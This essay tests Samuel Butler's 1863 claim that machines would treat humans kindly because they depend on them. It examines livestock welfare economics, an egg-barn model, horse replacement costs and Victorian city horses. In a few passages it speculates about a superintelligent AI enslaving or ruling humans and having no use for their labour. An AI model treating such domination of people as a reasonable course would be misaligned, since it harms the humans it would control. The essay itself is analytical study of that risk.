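# Does Being Useful Protect the Weaker Party? Evidence from Animals and the Case of Humans under Powerful AI

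## What is the hope, and how could history test it?

An artificial intelligence far more capable than people could end up deciding how people live. Some writers expect such a system to treat humans well because it would find them useful, and a sensible owner looks after what is useful. A sheep farmer proposed an early version of this idea before computers existed.

Samuel Butler (1835–1902) was an English writer who farmed in New Zealand for about four years as a young man. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter "Darwin Among the Machines", signed "Cellarius" and later reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). Butler had recently read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and applied its reasoning to machines. He wrote that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants, and that people kept giving them more power to regulate themselves.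 He predicted that over the ages machines would become the superior race, and that man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

Butler was at first cheerful about this prospect. He thought people would probably live better under the machines than in their "present wild state". People treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep "on the whole, with great kindness", and he expected the machines to "treat us kindly" because they would depend on humans as much as humans depend on the lower animals. He wrote that the machines would need people to feed them, repair them, help them reproduce and turn their dead into new machines. Butler asked his readers to imagine every animal in Great Britain except man dying at once, with all foreign trade cut off. He argued that the loss of human life would be terrible, and that machines would fare as badly or worse without mankind.

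Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Humans depend on their domestic animals.
2. Humans treat those animals kindly, on the whole.
3. The dependence is the reason for the kindness.
4. Machines will depend on humans at least as heavily.
5. So machines will treat humans kindly.

Butler never stated the third step, but the conclusion depends on it. If Victorians were kind to their dogs out of fondness, we can't predict how a machine would treat people from its need for stokers and mechanics. Only the fourth step is about machines. The second is a factual claim about animals that anyone can check against the record. The third is harder to check, but we can test it by looking at what happened to animals as their usefulness rose and fell.

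Butler knew that the fourth step might be temporary, since machines depended on man for the continuance of their species only until they developed reproductive organs of their own. He promised that this part of their economy would always remain in human hands, but a few lines later he admitted that the organs might develop after all, since human interest lay in that direction and machinery was already helping to make machinery. He closed by calling for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. It is hard to say how much of this he meant. Two years later, as the history *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, he published a second letter that described machines as extra limbs of the human body rather than a rival species.

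The reasoning began as a joke, but researchers now take it seriously. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even an AI that enslaved humans would have a selfish reason to spare them needless cruelty. Lo and Zhao (2026) test "Butler's conjecture" in a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* and find that it holds only under some conditions.

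### The argument in *Erewhon*

Butler returned to the machines in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator visits a country that destroyed most of its machinery centuries earlier, and he translates the treatise that started the revolt. In *The Machines*, the last of the three chapters on the treatise, Butler repeats the case for kindly machines almost word for word. The one large change is that the treatise's author reports it as other people's opinion and despises them for it. He complains that many seem ready to acquiesce in "so dishonourable a future".

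The opinion has also become less comforting. It now holds that the machines will "rule us with a rod of iron", though they will not eat us, and that slaves are tolerably happy if they have good masters. On this view, the change will come too gradually to shock anyone, and most people will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing at a lower price. There is no cause for anxiety about human happiness so long as man remains "in any way profitable to the machines". The 1863 letter had tied kindness to dependence in general, but here good treatment explicitly requires that humans stay profitable, the same condition that applies to livestock.

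The treatise's author replies that he has nothing in common with people who can argue this way. He is horrified by the thought of his race being surpassed, and he wants the country to destroy every mechanical improvement of the previous three hundred years. This is an odd rebuttal, because he disputes neither the prediction nor the claim about animals. His complaint concerns rank and self-respect, so it would stand even if the machines fed and housed their humans very well. Neither the hopeful version of the argument nor the hostile one includes any attempt to find out whether horses, dogs, cattle and sheep were in fact doing well.

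### Four things usefulness might secure

Testing that claim requires defining a few terms. The *weaker party* is the side that cannot stop the other from deciding how it lives. *Instrumental value* is the value something has as a means to someone else's ends, rather than for its own sake. *Welfare* is how well a life goes for the one living it, including health, suffering and freedom to act, and is separate from how many such lives there are. A *substitute* is anything that does the same job for the stronger party at lower cost. An *independent protection* is a safeguard that holds whether or not the protected party is useful, such as a law, a right or affection. In these terms, Butler's hope is that instrumental value can secure the weaker party's welfare without any independent protection.

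"Secure" can mean several things, and Butler's farming accounts show the differences rather well. In 1863, the year of the letter, he published *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement*, about setting up as a sheep farmer. St John's College, his old Cambridge college, says on its page on the book that he had written most of it for his family, so the sums in it are those of a man deciding what to do with money from home.

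One scheme was to buy 500 one-year-old ewes for £625 and place them with a farmer who had grass to spare. Butler reckoned that after seven years the flock would have grown about fivefold, to 2,582 sheep, and earned £1,067 10s. from wool. So usefulness can first of all increase an animal's numbers, because farmers breed sheep that are profitable.

Usefulness protected the size of the flock, but it protected each ewe only as far as she was troublesome to replace. Under the usual contract, the farmer had to replace any sheep that died with one of the same age. This gave him a reason to keep deaths down, but only to save the price of another ewe. The investor had no reason to care which animals came back to him.

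The third consideration is the animal's welfare while it is in use. The accounts don't record this, because welfare affects them only through wool, lambs and deaths. Butler did notice it elsewhere. When he arrived, he and a companion walked up from the port and put their bags on the pack-horse that crossed the hill every day ("poor pack-horse!"). He thought the cattle on the slopes "had but poor times of it". A newcomer's brief impressions are weak evidence of how cattle lived in Canterbury, but Butler formed them before he wrote about great kindness.

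The last question is what happens to an animal when it is no longer useful. An eight-year-old ewe has lost some of her teeth and trails at the back of the mob. Butler guessed that such sheep might still fetch about 15 shillings a head, but to avoid flattering the investment he told his readers to "count these 700 old sheep as worth nothing at all". His valuation does not tell us how the ewes ended. *Sixty Years Ago*, in the *Times-Age*, later recalled what happened to surplus sheep in the same district around 1878, before meat freezing gave farmers a market for mutton. Wool still paid fairly well and sheep as a kind were as useful as ever, but farmers sold those the grass could not carry by the thousand, to be boiled down for tallow at fourpence or fivepence each.

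These four outcomes (numbers, survival of the individual, welfare, and care after use) can be good or bad in any combination, so we need to check all four in each case from the history of animals or unfree people. For example, a breed can grow in number while its members suffer, and an owner can treat an animal well for ten years and then have it shot.

The easiest mistake is to treat the number of animals as a measure of their welfare, and Butler may have made it. He wrote that there could be "no doubt" that meat-eating had added far more to the happiness of the lower animals than it had taken away. He gave no reason, but it was probably that people who eat mutton keep more sheep. The best-known version of this thought came later from Leslie Stephen, a Victorian man of letters, who wrote that nobody has more at stake in "the demand for bacon" than the pig, and that pigs would not exist in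 a wholly Jewish world. The philosopher D. G. Ritchie added that in a vegetarian world there would hardly be sheep or cattle "well cared for, and guarded against starvation".

Henry Salt criticized both men in *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896), a short article in a vegetarian magazine. Salt's pig points out that nobody consulted it before its birth and that it never agreed to be butchered in exchange for life. Salt thought the fallacy was to bring another existence into a question that concerns only this one. He wrote that nobody can show that being born is an advantage to the pig, so the bacon-eater cannot claim anything in return for it. The article describes the actual pig as "filthily housed and fed".

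Salt's stronger claim is open to dispute. Someone who thinks a happy life is good for the creature that lives it may well count being born as a benefit. But they still have to find out whether the life is happy, and the number of pigs doesn't show that. Ritchie at least saw this, since "well cared for" is a factual claim about welfare, but he offered no evidence for it.

### What would count for and against

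If usefulness protects the weaker party, animals that earned more for their owners should have lived better than similar animals that earned less. When a kind of animal became more valuable, its members' lives should have improved, or at least held steady. Owners should have spent money on rest, feed and medicine because doing so was profitable, even without laws or compassion to motivate them. Such findings would support Butler's third step as well as his second.

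It would count against the hope if some kind of animal became more productive while its life got worse, or if an owner found it cheaper to work an animal to death and buy another than to keep the first in good condition. It would also count against the hope if good treatment followed affection or legislation, with useful and useless animals faring equally well under the same law. That would be good for the animals, but it would mean they were protected by something other than their usefulness, and that it would be a mistake to rely on usefulness alone.

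We can learn most from times when usefulness changes quickly and little else does, especially when a substitute arrives. Butler paid £55 for a horse called Doctor and explained that in the settlement a horse was an absolute necessity: "he is your carriage, your coach, and your railway train". Horses were about to lose jobs like these. What owners did with their horses afterwards shows how much their earlier care had depended on needing them.

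Evidence that useful animals receive some care does not show that they have good lives. Nearly every owner feeds a working animal, but Butler held out the hope of more than food. The baseline also matters. Butler compared domestic life with life in the wild, and some domestic animals may well be safer and better fed than their wild ancestors were. People today do not live in a wild state in any sense that supports his comparison, so life under powerful AI should be compared with the lives and liberties they already have. They could live better than a wild ox and still be much worse off than they are now.

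Even with good evidence, the test has limits because unlike horses, humans can talk, organise, own property and refuse terms. The history of enslaved and other unfree people offers a closer comparison, because they had human abilities but could not use them freely.

An AI also differs from a human owner in ways that could make it treat humans better or worse. Butler imagined machines with no jealousy, greed or impure desires, which would remove some of the usual causes of cruelty. But a farmer can recognise an animal's pain and may grow fond of it, and a machine might do neither. An AI may also have no need for human labour. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond the best humans at nearly every mental task, would have no use for forced human labour, since robots are cheaper and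 more reliable for physical work and it would need no forced human thinking. It adds that keeping humans well would probably cost such a system next to nothing. If both points are right, human welfare would depend on whether the AI was willing to pay that small cost, and hardly at all on whether humans were useful.

So the animal record can count more strongly against the hope than for it. If usefulness often failed to protect animals from owners who needed them and could pity them, it is hard to see why it would be enough to protect humans from a powerful AI that may do neither. If useful animals mostly lived well, someone would still have to show that they did so because they were useful and not because their owners pitied them.

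## Why would a self-interested owner look after a useful animal?

Butler never explained how an animal's usefulness would lead its owner to treat it kindly, but livestock producers do. *Animal Welfare Economics* (Lusk and Norwood, 2011) reports that they usually say "Profitable animals are happy animals" or "I can't make money if my animals aren't well cared for." A hungry, sick or frightened animal grows slowly, lays fewer eggs and gives less milk, so an owner who wants the money has to look after the animal, whatever he feels about it.

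The American chicken industry tells the public that farmers benefit from treating their birds well. *Animal Welfare for Broiler Chickens*, a statement from the National Chicken Council, the industry's trade association, calls proper treatment an ethical obligation that also "makes good business sense". The council's *Our Commitment to Chicken Welfare Since Day One* (2021) says that birds need adequate space to stay healthy, so providing it is "always in the farmers' best interests". A trade association would be expected to say this, but people who aren't promoting an industry believe it too. *For the Sake of Production—And the Animal, and Me* found that by far the most common view among students at Danish agricultural colleges was that welfare matters because it raises productivity. A first-year student named Rie said that pigs and cows must have feed and water "because without it they cannot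 produce".

Stanley Curtis, an animal scientist at the University of Illinois, turned the farmers' saying into a scientific proposal, which The Pig Site's *Performance Traits Best Measure of Animal Welfare* (2007) summarises. Curtis argued that growth and fertility are easy to measure and drop early when something is wrong, while an animal's feelings can't be measured objectively, even in a laboratory. Until scientists understand what animals feel, he proposed, the best indicator of an animal's state is how well it produces and reproduces relative to its potential. If Curtis is right, a farmer who watches his yields closely to protect his income is also monitoring his animals' welfare.

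Temple Grandin, who did her doctorate with Curtis, agrees that scientists should measure welfare objectively but thinks output reflects only part of it. For her doctoral research, she gave pigs things to chew and used a counter to record each tug. The pigs preferred a cloth strip or a rubber hose to a metal chain, and the counts were as objective a measure as weight. A pig without a hose might fatten just as fast, in which case its owner would have no financial reason to provide one.

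### Seven ways that good welfare pays

Marian Stamp Dawkins, a zoologist at Oxford, sets out the business case in more detail in *Animal welfare and efficient farming* (2016). She defines good welfare as an animal being healthy and having what it wants, and lists seven ways people profit from it.

The most obvious benefit to the owner is that fewer animals die before the farmer can sell them. Cold, hunger and infection kill many newborn lambs, calves and piglets, so preventing those deaths helps both the farmer and the animals. Better health also pays when the animal would have survived anyway. Treating a sheep for footrot, a painful hoof infection, improves her body condition, the number of lambs she has and their growth. Straw bedding for dairy cows reduces foot disorders and can repay its cost. Good care can also improve product quality. Chickens with skin burns on their legs sell for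 less as carcasses, and gentler handling of pigs on the way to slaughter can improve the meat. A more speculative benefit is that animals under less stress might need fewer antibiotics, because long-term stress weakens the immune system.

The other three benefits reach the farmer less directly, if at all. Healthier flocks are less likely to carry *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter*, and much of that benefit goes to the people who eat the birds. Good conditions help a farm keep staff who take pride in their animals, and help a food company keep customers who care about the animals. Some shoppers will pay extra for humane products, although Dawkins warns that many say so in surveys and then buy the cheapest. These staff and shoppers reward good treatment because they already care about animals, so an owner who dealt with no such people would lose this part of the incentive.

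Most of the direct gains concern health, the first half of Dawkins's definition. She reports less about the profit from giving animals what they want, and she does not claim that good treatment always pays. Lowering stocking density is among the most expensive improvements because the farmer raises fewer animals in the same building. She thinks conflicts between welfare and profit are common but may be smaller than people suppose, and that research could reduce them further.

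### McInerney's curve

John McInerney (2002), an agricultural economist at the University of Exeter, plotted animal welfare against productivity to show where the interests of owner and animal diverge. His curve starts at point A, with a wild animal that nobody is trying to use. People then domesticate it, feed and shelter it, treat its diseases and keep predators away. Its productivity and welfare rise together until welfare peaks at point B, so the producers' saying is true up to that point.

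Past B, an owner can still get more out of the animal by breeding it for yield, confining it and managing its life more tightly, but each gain now reduces its welfare. The curve slopes down more and more steeply, so each further gain in output harms the animal more than the last. Point D is the legal minimum, below which society considers the treatment cruel and forbids it. Further down, at C, the animal cannot survive the strain, and production collapses. McInerney thinks most farmers and consumers would choose a point between B and D, accepting some loss of welfare in return for cheaper food.

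Owners have a reason to go past B because using up an animal's welfare costs them nothing. A farmer pays for feed and buildings, so he uses them sparingly, but nobody bills him for a hen's discomfort. McInerney, in *In what sense does animal welfare have an economic value?*, therefore calls welfare a "free good" and says that people inevitably over-exploit such goods. He adds that it would not be rational to pay for a change in husbandry that benefited only the animals. Where nobody values welfare, an owner's own interest is to farm as close to C as he safely can, stopping only when the animals are close to breaking down. The law makes him stop earlier, at D.

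The New Zealand Institute of Economic Research compares a farm animal to a tractor, which also needs careful use to stay productive. In *Turkey economics* (2009), its short note on McInerney's framework, the institute doubts that any commercial farm operates at the top of the curve, "as we do not farm exclusively for the animals' benefit".

The curve is a conceptual model, as McInerney says, and he did not draw it from data. Harvey and Hubbard (2013), in *Reconsidering the political economy of farm animal welfare*, explain that it is hard to measure because scientists have no commonly accepted measure of welfare and few data cover welfare and productivity together. The height of point A is also a guess, because it depends on a judgment of how good life in the wild is. So the curve can explain how an industry could take real care of its animals and still make their lives worse, but we cannot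 use it to tell how far down the curve any particular farm has gone.

Harvey and Hubbard also show how Dawkins's examples fit the curve. They treat it as a frontier, meaning the best combinations of welfare and output that farmers can reach with current knowledge. A badly run farm lies inside the frontier and can improve both welfare and output at once. For example, Lawrence and Vigors (2020), in *Farm animal welfare*, describe a study in which dairy farms with little lameness used more labour and space, but gained enough extra milk to more than cover the cost. Yet lameness has stayed at about the same level since the 1990s. Some owners evidently fail to provide even the care that would make them money, and the farmers who most need training are often the least likely to look for it.

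Competition gradually corrects such mistakes as careless farms improve or close, but the benefit to the animals is limited. The industry moves towards the frontier, where any further gain in welfare reduces output, so the most efficient industries run out of profitable welfare improvements soonest.

New knowledge can let farmers improve welfare without giving up output. Dawkins hopes for sturdier breeds and for cameras that detect leg problems in a flock before a person would notice them. The poultry breeding company Aviagen says in *Why animal welfare matters* (2026) that more than a third of its breeding focus goes to traits related to health and welfare. But a farmer who gets a sturdier bird can either let it live better or get more meat from it, and the second choice earns more if buyers pay only for meat.

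### The egg barn

The conflict can arise even when welfare and productivity barely diverge at high yields. Lusk and Norwood built an example in which this is the case, and the farmer still makes more money by treating the hens badly.

Their farmer has a barn with 50 million square inches of floor, about eight acres, and must decide how many hens to put in it. Each hen lays more when she is happier. If *S* is the space per hen in square inches, the eggs she lays in a year (*E*) and her welfare (*W*) are:

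*E* = 4.667*S* − 0.01556*S*²

*W* = 4.7*S* − 0.014*S*²

As space per hen increases, both curves rise to a peak and then fall. A hen packed in too tightly is miserable and lays little, while a hen with too much room may be lonely and burns energy wandering. Laying peaks at 150 square inches per hen and welfare at about 168. Across the range in the example, the two curves have a correlation of 0.99, which is close to the best case for the producers' claim.

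An egg sells for 0.1 and a hen costs 1 to keep. The farmer's profit is the number of hens multiplied by what each one earns after her cost. A full barn holds 50,000,000/*S* hens, so:

Profit = (50,000,000/*S*) × (0.1*E* − 1)

Putting in the formula for *E* and multiplying out gives:

Profit = 50,000,000 × (0.4667 − 0.001556*S* − 1/*S*)

Profit is highest where a small change in space makes almost no difference to it. This happens when 1/*S*² = 0.001556, or *S* ≈ 25.4 square inches. The barn then holds about 1.97 million hens, and each lays about 108 eggs. The table compares the three possible aims, using the same formulas to calculate profits and welfare shares.

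| The farmer maximises | Space per hen (sq in) | Hens | Eggs per hen | Total eggs | Profit | Welfare per hen, as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare per hen | 168 | 298,000 | 345 | 103 million | 10 million | 100% |
| Eggs per hen | 150 | 333,000 | 350 | 117 million | 11 million | 99% |
| Profit | 25 | 1.97 million | 108 | 213 million | 19 million | 28% |

A farmer earns money from the whole barn, and the barn produces far more eggs when he fills it with miserable hens that each lay less than a third of what they could. Curtis and the producers instead have in mind a farmer who wants the most eggs from each hen. His hens would have 99% of the best welfare available to them.

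In this model, each extra hen reduces how much the others lay, but total output keeps rising, so the fall in laying alone never stops the owner from adding hens. He stops at 1.97 million only because each hen costs him 1. His decision doesn't depend on the welfare formula, so he would choose the same number even if the hens suffered ten times as much at that density.

Lusk and Norwood stress that the numbers are invented, and the answer is extreme. Twenty-five square inches is a five-inch square, smaller than a real hen. If hens stopped laying below some minimum space, the most profitable barn would be roomier, but it would still give each hen less than 150 square inches. At the peak of the laying curve, taking a little space from each hen barely reduces how many eggs she lays, and the farmer can use that space to fit in more hens. As long as hens are profitable at that point, he gains by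 crowding them slightly more. Dawkins notes the same incentive on real broiler farms, where financial returns rise with stocking density, as do lameness, bruising and scratching.

The National Chicken Council's claim about space is therefore true only if "adequate" means adequate for the farmer's purposes. It is in his interest to give the birds enough room to keep the flock productive, which can be much less than what would be best for each bird.

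The hen's cost to the farmer protects her, while a higher egg price leaves her with less space. The most profitable space per hen, in square inches, is √(cost per hen / (0.01556 × price per egg)). If a hen cost 4 instead of 1, the farmer would give each one twice the room. He would give her the full 150 square inches only if she cost 35, which is everything her 350 eggs sell for, so the barn would earn nothing. If she still cost 1 and the price of eggs doubled, she would be more useful to him, but her space would shrink from 25 square inches to 18.

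That last result depends on the barn having a fixed size. A farmer who could buy more space at a steady price would give each hen more when egg prices rose, because each extra egg would be worth more. He would still stop short of 150 square inches, since the last inch before the peak adds almost no eggs but still costs money. Lusk and Norwood extend the point to feed, bedding, labour and medicine, saying that whenever an input costs money, the most profitable amount is less than the animal would prefer. The gap depends on the input and may be small in some cases.

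Someone who added up the welfare of all the hens might still prefer the crowded barn, since multiplying welfare per hen by the number of hens gives it nearly twice the total of the roomy one. The crowded barn's total is higher because the formula sets the welfare of a hen with no space at zero, and so counts every hen with any space as a gain, whether or not a life on 25 square inches is worth living.

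### The price of the next horse

The barn example is about how many animals to keep. An owner of working animals also has to decide how hard to work each one. To do that, he needs to know its *replacement cost*, which is what he must spend to get another animal that can do the same work.

In an invented example, a carter who works his horse hard earns 50 a year from it after feed and stabling, but the horse lasts only 4 years. If he works it gently, he earns 35 a year for 8 years. Over the horse's life, he earns 280 by working it gently and only 200 by working it hard, so gentle treatment looks more profitable.

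The carter, though, needs a horse for all 8 years. If he works his horses hard he will use up two of them, which together earn 400. Call the price of a horse *P*. Ignoring interest, his 8 years bring in:

- 400 − 2*P* with hard use
- 280 − *P* with gentle use

Hard use pays better when a new horse costs less than 120, because 400 − 2*P* is then more than 280 − *P*. At a price of 80, the owner makes 240 by wearing out two horses and 200 by looking after one. At 150, he makes 100 by wearing out two and 130 by looking after one, so he looks after his horse even though he cares no more about it than before.

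Greater usefulness protects a horse if it raises the horse's price, because the owner then has more to lose. But if it raises only the horse's yearly earnings, it gives the owner more reason to work the horse hard. Suppose trade improves and yearly earnings double, to 100 under hard use and 70 under lighter use. Hard use is now more profitable at any horse price below 240. Unless the price also doubles, a carter who used to spare the horse may now profit more by working it to death.

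The price of a horse may well rise, since carters who wear out their horses twice as fast need to buy twice as many. But if breeders can supply the extra horses at the old cost, the price will fall again, and owners will lose the extra reason it gave them to look after their horses. More horses will then be bred than before, and each will live half as long.

The example assumes that gentle use doubles a horse's working life. If it added only a few months, the case for hard use would be stronger, and if hard use crippled a horse within weeks, a sensible carter would avoid it. Real owners also grow fond of their animals or worry about what the neighbours think. The calculation leaves these motives out because Butler's hope depends on usefulness alone being enough to protect the weaker party.

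### What to expect from the record

If owners act from self-interest, we would expect them to provide the care whose neglect would lose them money, such as feed, water, shelter and treatment for diseases that cut output. We would expect them to spend less on room to move, company or pain relief, unless these happen to pay. Present-day farmers describe something close to this. *Interpretive Summary* (Hötzel, Nogueira and colleagues, 2025), a review of farmers' attitudes, concludes that farmers recognise the importance of animals' emotions and natural living but tend to put productivity and health first in practice. In *Animal welfare and sustainability in pork production*, a pilot study of North American pig farmers and veterinarians, 30% of respondents raised the conflict between welfare and profit. One described a farm making only $3 a pig, where any spending beyond the available cash is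 "the end of the conversation". Another said that pain medication is hard to justify without a direct financial return.

The people who give such answers mostly accept that good welfare helps production. They can believe the producers' saying about care in general and still find that the next improvement doesn't pay, because they are deciding whether to provide a little more care or a little less.

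Self-interest should also protect expensive animals better than cheap ones. Dawkins points out that one chicken's death matters little to a farm that may rear over 3 million a year, and that mortality is worth reducing only because the numbers are so large. A farmer has more reason to call a vet for a cow than for a chicken. Economists' welfare rankings of farm types roughly fit this. Harvey and Hubbard put broilers and caged hens at the bottom, with high-yielding dairy cows perhaps slightly above them. But they put hill sheep near the top, and a sheep is worth much less than a cow, so price cannot be the whole explanation. The rankings are also the economists' judgements rather than measurements.

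The clearest prediction is that a self-interested owner will stop looking after an animal once it is no longer useful. McInerney observes that people show concern for farm animals during their productive lives, until "their life has no further economic value". Suppose the carter's gently worked horse is now too old to pull and eats 10 worth of hay a year. It has earned him 280, but he has that money whether or not he keeps the horse, and keeping it will cost him 10 next year. To make the most money, he should sell it to a slaughterman for whatever he can get. The same would be true of a healthy five-year-old horse if a machine had started to do its work for less and nobody else wanted to buy it for work. An owner who turned either horse out to grass for the rest of its life would have some reason other than profit.

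## What did usefulness secure for working animals?

In 1872 an influenza-like disease spread through the horses of North America. Philadelphia came to a halt for several days, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia. Elsewhere, delivery firms and fire companies shut down, and a few cities paid gangs of men a dollar a day to pull the streetcars by hand. No engine could yet do the horses' work in crowded streets. If being needed protects an animal, it should have protected these horses. Their owners left plenty of figures on how the horses lived, so we can check whether it did.

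### Food, rest and medicine

Most American cities ran horsecars, small passenger cars that horses pulled along street rails. Invention & Technology's *Horse Power* describes how the companies kept their animals. A car was out for twelve to fourteen hours a day, but managers thought a horse should never work more than six hours and preferred three. Each two-horse car therefore needed about nine horses. The horses had a day off each week, and stablemen kept resting horses apart from the others so they could sleep. A line that needed 1,000 horses kept 1,200, to allow for sickness and bad traffic. Horses accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of operating costs.

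London's omnibuses, which ran without rails, worked in a similar way. According to *The Scenery of London*, each omnibus had eleven horses, with ten working while one rested in turn. Each pair made one round trip a day, and a driver who thought a horse looked tired could ask for it to go out last. In the 1860s the largest operator, the London General Omnibus Company, had about 6,000 horses. It fed each one sixteen pounds of oats and ten pounds of hay and straw a day, and paid vets four guineas a year for every ten horses. The company's 1876 horse book, now in the TfL Corporate Archives, lists horses named Smiler, Hercules and Champagne.

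Owners fed London's cab horses well because it paid. In *The Cab Horse* (1893), a chapter of his survey of London's horses, the journalist W. J. Gordon reports that a hansom horse ate about a sack of corn a week. He explains that owners fed their horses this much to get "the maximum of work out of them during their short career". They stopped where more food would bring no more work.

Horses also gained a medical profession. A group set out in 1791 to found a veterinary college in London on the model of one in Lyon, and The History of London's *Horses and carriages in the Victorian era* dates its royal charter to 1844. Much of what early British vets knew concerned horses, because horse owners were the ones who would pay for treatment. In 1894 The Spectator wrote that better stables, good food and regular days of rest had lengthened the London horse's life and improved its physique. This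 is evidence for Butler's side, since Londoners would probably not have built the same system of feed, rest and medicine for an animal they had no use for.

Still, some of the improvement went into heavier work. The same article reports that three brewery horses did the work that four had done twenty years earlier, partly because the vans and roads had also improved. The brewers used the horses' greater strength to manage with fewer of them rather than to give each horse an easier day.

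Medical care was also uneven. At the 1884 convention of American street-railway managers, a Mr White said that his company had about 1,150 horses and no vet. When a case puzzled the staff, they sent for one and remembered the advice for next time.

Working horses were housed worse than they were fed. In 1891, Montreal's health inspector reported that the city's 3,000 horse stables were generally "not drained or ventilated" (Olson, *The Urban Horse and the Shaping of Montreal, 1840–1914*). Chicago's stables were often wooden firetraps full of hay (Chicago Public Library, *Horses Go Out of Business*). A horse that missed its feed worked badly the next day, but it could stand in a foul stable for months before its owner lost any money, and even then he might never trace the loss to poor drainage.

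### How long they lasted

Sources disagree about how long city horses lasted. American Heritage's *Urban Pollution* gives the average streetcar horse a life expectancy of "barely two years". The managers at the 1884 convention, whose debate the Street Railway Journal printed the following April, spoke of four to eight years of service.

The companies' purchases support the managers. According to Invention & Technology, street railways owned about 100,000 horses and bought about 25,000 a year. If the total had been steady, each horse would have stayed four years on average. Because the industry was growing, some of the new horses were additions rather than replacements, so the true average was a little longer. Two years can't have been typical of the whole industry, though it may have been right for the worst lines.

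Many horses left service alive because companies sold them while they could still work. Montreal's street railway reported that 2.5 per cent of its horses died each year, whereas Mr Thurston of Jersey City gave a death rate of about 14.5 per cent and a selling rate of about 10, so more of his horses died than were sold. When someone asked how much blind and lame horses sold for, the chairman replied that it depended on whether companies "work their horses to death" or sell them while they can still do a day's work, and nobody seems to have objected to his wording.

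Street work also injured horses. Asphalt and cobbles were slipperier than dirt roads, and horses often fell on them, as American Heritage describes. Some vets recommended rubber-padded horseshoes, but few owners used them. A horse that broke a leg was usually killed on the spot. New York removed 15,000 dead horses from its streets in 1880, when New York and Brooklyn together had between 150,000 and 175,000 horses.

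### Why hard use could be cheaper

The managers knew that lighter work made horses last longer. Mr Parsons of Philadelphia wanted nineteen to twenty-one miles a day from each horse, and his horses lasted four years. Mr Robillard's horses did fourteen miles a day and lasted "fully eight years". Parsons found this hard to believe and suspected that such companies kept a lot of spare horses.

The table shows what each policy would cost a company that needed 140 horse-miles of work a day, if both men were right. It uses a price of $155 per horse because Boston's largest line paid $150 to $160.

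| | Parsons | Robillard |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per horse per day | 20 | 14 |
| Years of service | 4 | 8 |
| Horses needed | 7 | 10 |
| Horses bought per year | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Yearly cost of buying them | $271 | $194 |

Each of Robillard's horses covered 40 per cent more ground over its working life than one of Parsons's, and Robillard spent $77 a year less on new horses. But he had three more horses to keep, so Parsons's way was cheaper unless Robillard could feed, shoe, house and groom a horse for less than about $26 a year.

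Keeping a horse cost more than that. The same issue of the Journal gives yearly figures for a twenty-car line: $8,700 for feed, $4,500 for stablemen, $2,680 for shoeing, $600 for harness and $4,000 for new horses. At ten horses to a car, feed alone cost about $43 a horse. The figures came from an inventor who wanted to sell compressed-air cars and so had reason to make horses look expensive, but even if the true feed bill was a third lower, the company would save money by using its horses up. Horses that work harder eat more, which narrows the gap. The managers also had different roads and may have counted miles differently, so this shows only the direction of the incentive.

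The carter in the earlier example compared a horse's price with what it earned him. The street railways' figures also include the upkeep of the whole stable. A horse eats every day, including its days of rest, so an owner with high feed bills wants fewer horses, each doing more work. The expense of keeping horses fit therefore also gave owners a reason to wear them out.

Some managers thought rest would pay for itself. The association's secretary said that companies that gave each horse one day off in seven gained about 15 per cent from longer working lives, even after losing the day's work. Invention & Technology's account describes a weekly day off, but this was probably good practice rather than universal, since Thurston said that horses in and around New York worked all seven days. In Cincinnati, Sunday was the busiest day, with about a third more business than a weekday. The secretary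 wondered whether "the very nature of our business" deadened managers' consciences, so that running horses every day of the year seemed necessary.

### Did owners wear out cheap horses faster?

If replacement cost protects an animal, cheap horses should have had shorter working lives than expensive ones. The evidence is mixed. A London cab horse cost about £30 in 1893, lasted three years and then sold for £9. Omnibus horses cost about £26 in the 1860s and generally lasted three to four years, so these two cheap kinds seem to have had similar working lives. But by the time of *The Scenery of London*, omnibus horses lasted about five years on average.

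Carriage horses cost far more than cab horses, at £80 to £120, but lasted no longer in the job. The jobmasters who hired them out to wealthy families sent about three in ten to auction every year, though their customers were paying for looks, which a horse can lose long before it wears out. A London doctor's horse cost as much as a country doctor's but did not last as long, because it went out at all hours of the day and night. An owner could expect six years at most, according to Number One London's *The Jobmaster's Horse* (2018). How long a horse lasted seems to have depended at least as much on the kind of work as on the price.

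Horses also had short careers because buyers could easily replace them. *Car Horses Hard to Get*, a newspaper item from the first years of the electric streetcar, describes how New York companies had ordered horses by the hundred, much as they ordered hay. The price stayed close to $125. Dealers could supply horses of any age, because few lasted long enough in service for a few years' difference in age to matter. Although cities depended on horses, how hard each one worked was determined by how easily a company could replace it.

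### The person holding the reins

Most London cabmen hired their horse and cab by the day, so the person deciding how to treat the horse on the street was usually not its owner. Gordon writes that most of these men saw the horse as "a machine, hired out as one might hire out a tricycle". The driver only had to bring it back sound enough to avoid comment, and if he shortened its life by a month, the owner bore the loss. Masters who drove their own cabs took better care of their horses, though a few of the men who hired theirs followed the horse into the stable at night and treated it as a friend.

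A hansom horse ordinarily travelled forty miles a day, pulling half a ton even without passengers. Four-wheeled cabs were heavier and often had weaker horses. Their licences limited the number of passengers but not the luggage, and it seemed to be "nobody's business to keep down the load". Gordon once saw a thin bay mare pulling a wedding party up a long hill in Wandsworth, with five large people inside, a sixteen-stone woman on the box, three men on the roof and three youths hanging on behind. He admits that such parties were rare.

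Company drivers didn't own their horses either. The Street Railway Journal complained in July 1885 that many of them thought car-horses were made for blows, and told them that a horse's strength "does not improve with abuse". The complaint suggests that the owners' interest in healthy horses was not enough by itself to make drivers treat them well. Companies suspended drivers for running late, so a driver behind schedule had a strong reason to use the whip, even if it eventually cost his employer money.

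### Horses, ponies and the men who worked beside them

Invention & Technology states that drivers and conductors received far worse treatment than the horses. A horse worked three to six hours, then rested while the company paid for its food and stabling. The men worked twelve to sixteen hours with no lunch break and often no day off. One Baltimore conductor ate a dinner that his child handed up to him as the car went by, and got home after midnight.

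The men, unlike the horses, could resign, and they earned at least twice a day labourer's wage, so the two can't simply be ranked. But the comparison fits the calculation, because a dead horse cost the company about $150, while a sick conductor cost it nothing. Other men were waiting for his job, and the company did not pay him for days he missed.

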